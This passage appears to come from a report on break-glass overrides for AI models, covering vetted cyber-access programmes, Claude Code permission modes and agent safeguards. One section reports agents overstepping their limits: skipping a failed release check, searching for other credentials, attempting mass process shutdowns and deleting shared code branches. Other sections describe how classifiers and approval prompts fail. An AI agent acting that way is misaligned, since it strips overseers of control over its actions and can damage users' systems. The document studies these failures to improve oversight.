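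Companies also write most of the reports on their own outages. BTW Media points out that Facebook's account, though frank about several failures, wasn't an independent investigation. Cloudflare's claim that its new systems would have avoided both outages is also the company's own assessment. These reports are probably reliable on the sequence of technical events, which many engineers saw and could dispute, but they are less reliable on whether a manager had ignored earlier requests for a better emergency route.

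Drills could supply some of the missing numbers, because the organisers know how many people tried. If Cloudflare published how many of its 200 participants got into the systems they needed, and how long each took, engineers elsewhere could compare their own failure rate with Cloudflare's. That rate would apply only to practice runs, but reports on real outages can't provide a failure rate, however many are published.

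## Giving people access to AI models with fewer restrictions

Someone who asks an AI model for help breaking into a website may be a criminal or a security engineer whose employer wants its own site tested. The two requests can look identical, so the model's safeguards often block both. A hospital might let a nurse who is blocked despite having a legitimate reason break the glass. AI developers have mostly chosen vetted access instead, in which they check people beforehand and give those they approve a model with fewer restrictions.

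### Two layers of refusal

Developers train the model to decline certain requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and can block them regardless of how the model would have answered. An override has to get the user past both the model's refusals and the classifiers.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's models on requests for advanced security work, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with its classifiers and 2.0% without them, because the model itself still refused nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had further training for security work, completed 95.0%. Break-glass access that only switched off the classifiers would therefore be almost useless for these requests, and OpenAI would have to move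 the user to a different model. The test used unusually risky requests, though, and removing the classifiers probably helps more with ordinary defensive work.

Trained refusals are also getting firmer. OpenAI reports that its newer model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good for security, but a model that is harder to fool with a false story may also refuse people who truthfully explain why they need help. That would make it harder to offer an override that relies only on the user's explanation.

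Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on the outer layer. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can get Mythos. When Fable's classifiers catch a request for penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) or research biology, the answer comes from one of Anthropic's Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. This is gentler than a flat refusal, but Opus also has cyber classifiers and may itself refuse.

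Because Fable and Mythos share a model, Anthropic could presumably build an override by relaxing the classifiers for an hour. It has already decided which refusals it is willing to relax. In July 2026, Anthropic said its classifiers for Opus and its smaller Sonnet models blocked two kinds of request. One was work with almost no honest use, such as writing ransomware, and users could not apply through the ordinary form to have that block lifted. The other was "dual-use" work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a software flaw, and users could apply for permission to do it. Ferreira's access-control engine similarly distinguishes DENY from permission to break the glass, except that Anthropic's users have to wait for an answer.

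### Who gets approved

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people who could show they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since August its Daybreak programme has had two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers for defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red adds specially trained models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people authorised to look for flaws and prove that an attacker could use them. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and has them attest that their work is legitimate. Since 1 September it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password.

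OpenAI releases its strongest models more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave Astra to a small group first and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. The term "red team" in the second column means a group that attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses.

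| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
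| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence that they do security testing professionally. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Approval for cyber work leaves the biology safeguards in place, and life scientists apply through a separate programme.

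Honest applicants can still be turned down. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These judgements concern applicants' circumstances as much as their conduct. A hospital seldom has to make them when deciding whether one of its nurses may override a refusal.

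Both companies have widened their programmes since the start of October 2026. Anthropic replaced a single level of access with the three in the table, and later cut its target for Defense Access from seven business days to two. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards. OpenAI announced a new security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, a limited number of Daybreak Red customers got it first, under stricter identity rules and with more frequent check-ins with OpenAI for requests involving high-risk behaviour.

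### Permission that arrives after the emergency

Some refusals resemble a break-glass prompt but require the user to get approval before continuing. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a message from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that blocked his request and linked to a form where he could ask for an adjustment. He had to explain himself and wait a few days before Anthropic approved him, whereas break-glass access would have let him continue at once.

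Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a way for a refused user to state a reason, continue immediately and answer for it afterwards. Another company may offer one. OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on approving more people in advance, and Anthropic has also concentrated on blocking fewer harmless requests.

In access-control terms, an approved customer has a broader role, which she can use every day without declaring an emergency while the developer monitors her work in the background. Anthropic advises customers to treat each grant "like any other privileged access" and to give it only to the staff who need it. A broader role is sensible for a penetration tester, who would otherwise meet a refusal several times a day. If she had to override each refusal, her overrides would quickly become routine, as they seem to have for secretaries at Norway's Sørlandet hospital trust.

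Vetted access works less well for people who don't know in advance that they will need it. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a defender who was studying a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that targeted Claude Code. When he asked Claude Code which files the worm looked for and where it sent its findings, it refused and directed him to the application form. Even if applications are reviewed within the current target of two days, a worm could do most of its damage before he heard back.

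A small water company that discovers ransomware on a Saturday night would have to wait for approval to use a program like Defense Access if it had never applied. A developer could instead let a company whose identity it had already checked declare an incident, use the equivalent of Defense Access for 24 hours and explain its use to a reviewer on Monday. Anthropic already does something slightly similar when it gives qualified applicants a lower tier of access while it considers them for a higher one, but even the lower tier requires approval first.

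Approved customers can also lose access at a bad moment. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, which is either 25 or 75, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A manager who adds a 76th person during an attack could cut off the other 75 from that access. It would be safer to refuse only the extra person, or to let them in and ask the manager about it the next day.

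### The hospital's conditions, applied to AI

Later review works only if users are known and fear a sanction, overrides are rare, the log is informative, and any damage is limited. Some of these conditions hold for approved users of AI models, but very few hold for ordinary subscribers.

Developers can establish who an approved user is. An individual applying to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while a company supplies its address and registration number. An ordinary subscriber may have given the developer little more than an email address and a means of payment. The checks on approved users identify the customer, but not always the person typing. Software often connects to a model through an API key, a long password that several people can share, so a reviewer may not be able to tell who used it, as with a shared emergency login. Anthropic currently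 makes Defense Access customers replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting them for that tier.

An approved company faces heavier sanctions than a reprimand. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, false information on the application is a material breach of contract. OpenAI can end access without a refund, and if someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover claims by third parties, with no cap on its liability. These terms give a security firm good reason to supervise its staff closely. But someone who steals the firm's login has almost nothing to lose, so even certain detection might not deter them.

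Neither company publishes the number of requests it blocks, so it is hard to tell how often people would use an override, but both report changes in that number. Early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the count covered only those two fields, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

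Even rare overrides would add up on a large service. Suppose ten million people use a model each week and one in 1,000 overrides a refusal once. Reviewers would have 10,000 overrides a week, and at five minutes each they would need more than 800 hours, or about 20 full-time staff. Software could narrow down the cases, but the original classifier couldn't, because it had already flagged all of them. Vetted access needs far fewer decisions. One review of a Red Team application can cover 75 people for months, though it can't establish that each of their requests is proper.

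The log would be much better than a hospital's because a reviewer could read the whole conversation, while a privacy officer often has only the words "patient care" to explain the access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that using the model requires 30 days of data retention by default, and the Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated safety flags. But 30 days may be too short if a victim finds a break-in three months later. A transcript also can't show whether a website's owner agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, so a reviewer could ask to see that approval.

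Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep their conversations. Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded them. Eligible customers can now keep this arrangement while using Mythos 5.2, until Anthropic introduces a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure. The customer will then do any human review itself by default. Like a hospital checking its own staff, this should work reasonably well against a rogue employee, but it would do little if the organisation itself were misusing the model. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models where it can't see how customers use them, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

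Containing the harm is the hardest condition to meet. A developer can close a user's account, but an answer the user has copied is as hard to take back as a disclosed patient record and may harm many more people.

Security flaws can sometimes be fixed after an AI model reveals them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and reported it to Google, which fixed it. Once a company has fixed a flaw, instructions for exploiting it are useful only against people who haven't updated their software. There is no equivalent update that makes people immune to a new pathogen, so an override for biology would need much stronger protection before the model answers.

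### The case for a release valve

People who want easier access argue that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its classifiers can block legitimate defensive work. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that in November some security researchers complained that even Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with the safeguards removed.

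Defenders can download the same models, and some probably do. This resembles the claim that nurses borrow passwords when they are refused access, and the same evidence is missing. The researchers complain of a disadvantage, but nobody seems to have measured how many professionals switch to less guarded models after a refusal, or whether an override would bring them back. A developer can see that a customer stopped asking but not where she went next. One way to find out would be to survey people about what they did after their last refusal, and to survey them again after the developer has introduced an override for some of them.

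Switching also damages accountability less than borrowing a password, because it doesn't put a false name in the log. When a penetration tester moves to an open-weight model, her work no longer appears in OpenAI's records, but if it was legitimate, a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it. The stronger argument for giving her access is that she now does her job with a worse tool. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of intermittent effort. His firm had early access and OpenAI chose to publish his comment, so it isn't neutral evidence, but it suggests what a refused defender may be missing.

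Developers can reply that they are already removing unnecessary refusals without an override. Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 to interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often than before, partly because it had begun allowing Fable to look for software flaws. With the further 60% fall in cyber blocks for Fable 5.2, about 16 of every 100 blocks under the older safeguards would remain, though this figure is rough because the two comparisons cover different products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders would need to check this. If Anthropic is right, this is like a hospital correcting its roles, and it helps everyone, including people who would never fill in a form.

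This reply is convincing for routine work, but better classifiers will still make mistakes, and some will happen during emergencies. A low average refusal rate doesn't help the water company much if the model refuses on Saturday night. An override would be most useful for customers like this one, who are identifiable, rarely need it and can't wait two days.

### Stolen accounts, false reasons and answers that can't be recalled

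OpenAI requires hardware keys because it worries that attackers will take over approved accounts. An override open to every subscriber would make every stolen account more valuable, including those protected only by a reused password. A developer could address this risk by offering overrides only to people who log in with a hardware key and have already shown identification. That would exclude most subscribers, but they could still register before they needed an override.

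Users can also lie about their reasons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who hid their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen, but it cut off their access. People who go that far to hide their purpose would also lie on a form asking why they need access.

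People can lie during vetting too, but an applicant for Red Team Access has to supply evidence that a reviewer can check, while someone overriding a refusal would need only a plausible sentence. The developer would still have grounds to punish someone who gave a false reason, as OpenAI already does when someone submits a false application. This helps with a company that values its contract, but much less with someone using an invented identity.

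Later review has limits even when it works. By the time Anthropic noticed a suspicious pattern and blocked the researchers, they had presumably received some answers. AI also increases what one person can do with an answer. In an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic warned that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that even lone individuals can create threats that were impossible a year earlier. A hospital can tolerate a few improper overrides that it discovers the next day, but even one improper override might be too many for the most dangerous AI requests.

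The best reply is to limit what an override can unlock. A developer could allow overrides for analysing malware found on the customer's own computers, which mainly tells the customer what an attacker has already done. It could still require prior approval for writing new exploits and for research biology. Some requests would be hard to classify, because a detailed analysis of a worm could also help someone build another. The developer could make each override expire quickly, have a person read the conversation the next morning, and withdraw override access from anyone who had lied. It should start with a few hundred customers and publish how many overrides its reviewers judged justified, because that number isn't available from the hospital studies or the vetting programmes.

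## Overriding the limits on what AI agents may do

Refusals limit what a model will tell someone, but an AI agent also runs commands, changes files and calls other companies' services, so somebody has to limit its actions too. "Overriding" can mean that a person switches off the checks on an agent because its prompts slow her down, or that the agent gets past a check without asking her. It can also mean that a person reverses a decision made by an automated system, which is the power lawmakers usually mean by human oversight.

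### Switching off the prompts

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that when the company announced "auto mode" in March 2026, the default was still to ask the user before every file write and shell command. The current documentation, *permission modes*, describes six settings.

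| Mode | What happens when the agent proposes a risky action |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user answers a prompt |
| Accept edits | File edits inside the project go ahead, and the user answers prompts for most other commands |
| Plan | The agent proposes changes, and the user approves the plan before it edits anything |
| Auto | A second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks the action |
| Don't ask | The program refuses anything the user hasn't approved in advance |
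| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs at once |

Bypass mode is the closest of these to break-glass access. The user has to enable it when she starts a session. The first time, she sees a warning and must accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks. The program closes if she declines, and it doesn't show the warning again once she has accepted. Anthropic advises using the mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the user's machine. Employers can disable the mode for their staff.

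Bypass mode lacks much of what makes a hospital override reviewable. The user gives no reason, and nobody has to look at the session afterwards. It is also much broader, because the programmer approves commands without knowing what they will be, whereas a doctor who breaks the glass opens one record for a purpose she already knows.

Some limits still apply in bypass mode. An administrator's rule forbidding a command applies in every mode. If the agent tries to delete something like the user's whole home directory, the terminal still shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the program refuses the deletion, and after three unanswered prompts it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking. This is a good way to fail closed when the user is away. But Anthropic has since added a setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, that removes this prompt in bypass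 mode.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the figure as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused all the dangerous ones and nothing else would approve 99.9%, and a user who read nothing would approve 100%. Both would approve more than real users do, so many real refusals must have some other reason, such as a harmless command the user didn't want.

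Anthropic contrasts users' 3% refusal rate for commands with their 39% rejection rate for plans. The difference suggests that people read plans, but attentive users would reject plans more often than commands anyway, because a plan is a draft and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. A rise to 97% could be due to normalisation, or to the agent getting better at proposing what users want. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

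By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The share of users with some rule for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That is far too many for bypass mode to count as an exception, though it would be harmless if most of those sessions ran in disposable containers. Anthropic doesn't report how many did.

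The best evidence comes from a test in which the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

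The decline is consistent with habituation. However, even early in the session the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the failure can't be due to prompts they had already seen that day. They may have brought the habit from their own jobs, or failed to recognise the danger. They may also not have cared, since they were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, which could explain part of the decline.

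Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and caught only six that it missed. Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default for several plans, so it had a reason to want the manual prompts to look bad, but only a very large bias could explain a gap that wide.

To separate normalisation from harmless requests, researchers would need to show known bad commands to people doing their own work, with their employer's agreement and without running the commands. They could show them at random times and follow the same users through their first year. If users caught most of the commands when new but few once experienced, that would indicate normalisation. If they caught few at both stages, the prompts would be too hard to understand. Reviewers could also judge a random sample of approved commands to estimate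 how many should have been refused. Recording the time before each click would show which long commands users had approved too quickly to have read.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. A rise in automatic approvals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users have become careless. They may be supervising the agent by stepping in when needed, and the approval rate doesn't count those interruptions.

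### A better check in place of an override

Auto mode is meant to reduce how often people have to decide. Reading files and editing them inside the project mostly need no review, and the classifier reviews nearly everything else. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026 and in late October announced its extension to most Claude apps.

According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This applies the relief theory to agents, except that Gusto replaced the irritating check instead of offering a way past it. The classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. But the account comes from Anthropic and gives no figures for how often engineers bypassed the checks before and after the change.

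Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own modes, so those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The comparison is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, but both favor auto mode.

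Auto mode also makes errors. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised, and it let 17% of them through. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for people who previously skipped every check, but arguably a step back for anyone who read each command carefully. The company still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

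### An agent that skips the check itself

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one example adapted from the log, a preliminary check failed while an agent was releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began looking for other credentials. These actions resemble a nurse pressing an override button and borrowing a password, respectively, though no person had decided to do either.

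A case that Anthropic described in August 2026 shows how much damage an agent could do this way. During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In an older case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code project. Anthropic doesn't say how soon anyone noticed.

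Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness. The agent was working on the user's problem but went further than the user would have approved. It resembles a careless colleague more than a clerk who reads his neighbour's record, and threats of punishment work poorly on careless people.

Logging and later review may work even less well on AI agents than on people. Review deters people only if the sanction would hurt them. A nurse can lose her job, but it isn't clear what an agent can lose. Its operator can end the session or withdraw its permissions, but that threat will restrain the agent only if training has made the model avoid those outcomes. The developer can also retrain the model after a bad override, but this is more like correcting a procedure than threatening an employee. An agent may also start its next session with no record of what a reviewer concluded about the last one.

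Researchers could test whether logging changes agents' behavior by giving them identical tasks with and without a notice that somebody will review every override. Neither Anthropic's figures nor the design described below includes such a test. Until there is good evidence that it does, it makes more sense to aim sanctions at people than at agents. An engineer who gives an agent unrestricted access to a customer database can weigh the risk of losing her job, so the log should record who started the agent and what she allowed it to do.

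A typed reason is also weaker evidence when it comes from an agent, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost anything in a second, while a clerk with no business in a record may struggle to explain himself. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so the agent's account of why an action is safe can't affect its decision.

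Permission has to come from the user. According to Anthropic, the user's message must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. If the user tells the agent to wait for their review before releasing software, the agent can't lift that restriction by deciding for itself that the condition has been met. By default, the classifier also blocks an agent from approving its own code or launching another agent with the checks turned off.

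Interpreting consent is still difficult. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier detected the danger but treated an approval as covering it when it didn't. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and a colleague would probably ask what she meant.

### Keeping the emergency key away from agents

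An organisation can avoid much of this uncertainty by never letting an agent break the glass. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, propose a system in which agents hold no credentials that could change production systems. A change goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a specific change, such as opening one network port.
2. A separate system checks the proposal against the organisation's rules and signs a certificate for that change only.
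3. The broker, a program between the agent and the production systems, checks that the request matches the certificate and that nobody has used or revoked the certificate. It also checks that the target hasn't changed since the approval.
4. The broker creates a short-lived credential, makes the change and records the result.

If someone closes down that part of the network after the second step but before the third, the broker rejects the change even though the certificate is genuine.

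Emergency overrides follow a separate process in which an authorised person signs a request. The broker verifies the signature and makes the change only if the emergency policy permits it. Every override raises an alert and leaves a permanent log entry. In terms of Ferreira's model, the policy has no row that lets the agent's role break the glass. A person is therefore accountable for each override, but an agent that detects an outage at night may have to wait for someone to wake up.

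He and Yu tested nine kinds of improper request or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker rejected all of them. Most were violations of rules the broker was built to check, and none involved misuse of the emergency override. He and Yu regard such misuse as a threat, since they don't assume that local administrators are trustworthy. The emergency policy or a reviewer would still have to catch a dishonest administrator with a valid signature.

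The override also depends on the broker. If the service that tracks revoked certificates becomes unreachable, the broker starts refusing agents' requests within about five seconds, and a person can step in. But if the broker itself fails, it can't process the person's signed request. He and Yu recommend running several copies of the broker. Given Facebook's outage, an organisation would be wise to keep another override route that doesn't use the broker.

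An AI system could also decide whether to grant someone else's override. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studies trained software that can deny an access request, permit it, permit it with monitoring, permit it temporarily or escalate it. Because they don't trust this software, their model includes a simple fixed program, called a shield, that first checks each request against a list of absolute prohibitions. The software therefore can't grant a prohibited request, even in an emergency.

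This protects the organisation only if the list is right. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati took sentences from five public access policies that restrict an action to certain people and turned them into prohibitions. Of the 23 prohibitions they wrote themselves, 16 blocked something that the full policy allowed. Three language models did somewhat better, but 63 of their 109 prohibitions still had errors. The usual cause was an exception elsewhere in the policy. For example, one section might say that only doctors may change a prescription, while another lets pharmacists correct a dose.

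If used without checking, the lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access that the policies granted. That would pressure people to borrow passwords, and a block with no override would leave them no approved way to get access. Checking each prohibition against the whole policy solved the problem in these examples. The emergency rules are less well tested because they appear only in a made-up policy, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati don't claim that their results there would hold elsewhere.

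### Review at an agent's speed

He and Yu's test system handled up to 820 requests a second. At five minutes per request, a person would need about 68 hours to review one second's work. Few agents would be that busy, but even a much slower one can finish its work before a reviewer starts reading the log.

Software can sort an agent's actions before a person reviews them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions overnight and one that exceeds its authority. At the error rates Anthropic measured, the classifier would wrongly block about four of the harmless actions and have an 83% chance of blocking the bad one. An engineer could easily read the five or so blocked actions. But if the classifier missed the bad action, she would have to find it among nearly 1,000 other unblocked actions, with nothing to distinguish it.

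Repeated blocks are a useful warning. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. An unattended run has no user to ask, so Anthropic at first ended the run at that point. Under the current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action. This is less disruptive, but it makes a person less likely to notice that the agent kept running into a limit.

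Later review is most useful when someone can undo the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from a gate, which can stop it. An advisory review may be enough for edits to a project's files. Auto mode allows these edits without consulting the classifier, partly because programmers can inspect them in the project's version history. Povey proposed a similar approach for Unix in 1999.

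Sending confidential data outside the company is different because nobody can undo it. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve this. A user can still do it, but only by deliberately leaving auto mode or running the command herself.

### Overriding a decision instead of a safeguard

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, notes that under the Act people should be able to stop such a system and bring it to a safe state. He argues that neither the Act nor similar rules elsewhere fully specify who outside the operating organisation may do this, what evidence they need or what counts as a safe state.

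His own proposal covers automated control of electricity, buildings and traffic lights. It would let three groups pause a system, with longer pauses allowed for more deliberate decisions.

| Who may intervene | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers on duty | An immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| A designated city official | Harm to fairness, accessibility or service beyond an agreed limit | 72 hours |
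| A civic board with community members | Serious, lasting or widespread effects | 30 days |

A paused system switches to a fallback. Traffic lights, for example, return to a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. The city must test these fallbacks in advance, and reviews follow each intervention. The board must also give public notice and require a plan to fix the problem.

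Mushkani measures unfairness in power cuts with the ratio

D = (H₁ / B₁) / (H₂ / B₂)

where H is the electricity a group went without and B is what it would normally have used. Group 1 is customers with medical or accessibility needs, and group 2 is everyone else. In a simulated shortage, the automatic system cut 49.7 megawatt-hours from group 1 and 26.8 from group 2. Group 2 normally used about three times as much, so D was 5.61. An intervention was due once D reached 1.2. Under the fallback, the cuts were 14.2 and 62.3 megawatt-hours, and D fell to 0.69. The total shortage was the same, so other customers bore the cuts instead.

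In another simulation, a community centre turned its heating down at 8 pm, although older people stayed until 10. An override spared them two cold hours and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours. At simulated junctions, the typical pedestrian's wait fell from 90 seconds to 56, while the average vehicle lost six seconds.

All the data were synthetic. Mushkani's procedure applies the fallback automatically once a measurement crosses its limit, so the results mostly show that the fallbacks are fairer than the original controllers. They don't show whether an official would step in at the right moment or whether a board would use its 30 days well. A city could presumably have written the same fairness limits into the controller from the start, leaving less to override.

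Overriding a machine's decision takes control away from it, while overriding a safeguard lets it do more. An engineer who stops a heating program by mistake wastes some of the building's energy, but if she mistakenly waives an agent's checks, the damage may extend to everything the agent can reach. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop an automated system quickly, but to let only a few loosen its limits, for a narrow purpose and a short time.

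Stopping a system can be dangerous if nobody has tested the fallback. People also sometimes override a machine that was right, as when doctors dismiss correct drug alerts.

The number of overrides also means something different in each case. If staff rarely waive an agent's safeguards, that is reassuring as long as they haven't found another way around them. If staff rarely reverse automated decisions, the decisions may be very accurate, or staff may have stopped checking them. Anthropic's testers all had the power to refuse a dangerous command, and 910 of the 1,053 approved it, so a legal right to intervene would not have helped them.

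A permission prompt combines both kinds of override, since a user can click "no" to reverse the agent's choice or "yes" to lift a limit on the agent. For the most destructive commands, the answer defaults to "no" if nobody responds before the two-minute countdown ends, but an inattentive user can still approve one by clicking "yes" without reading the prompt.
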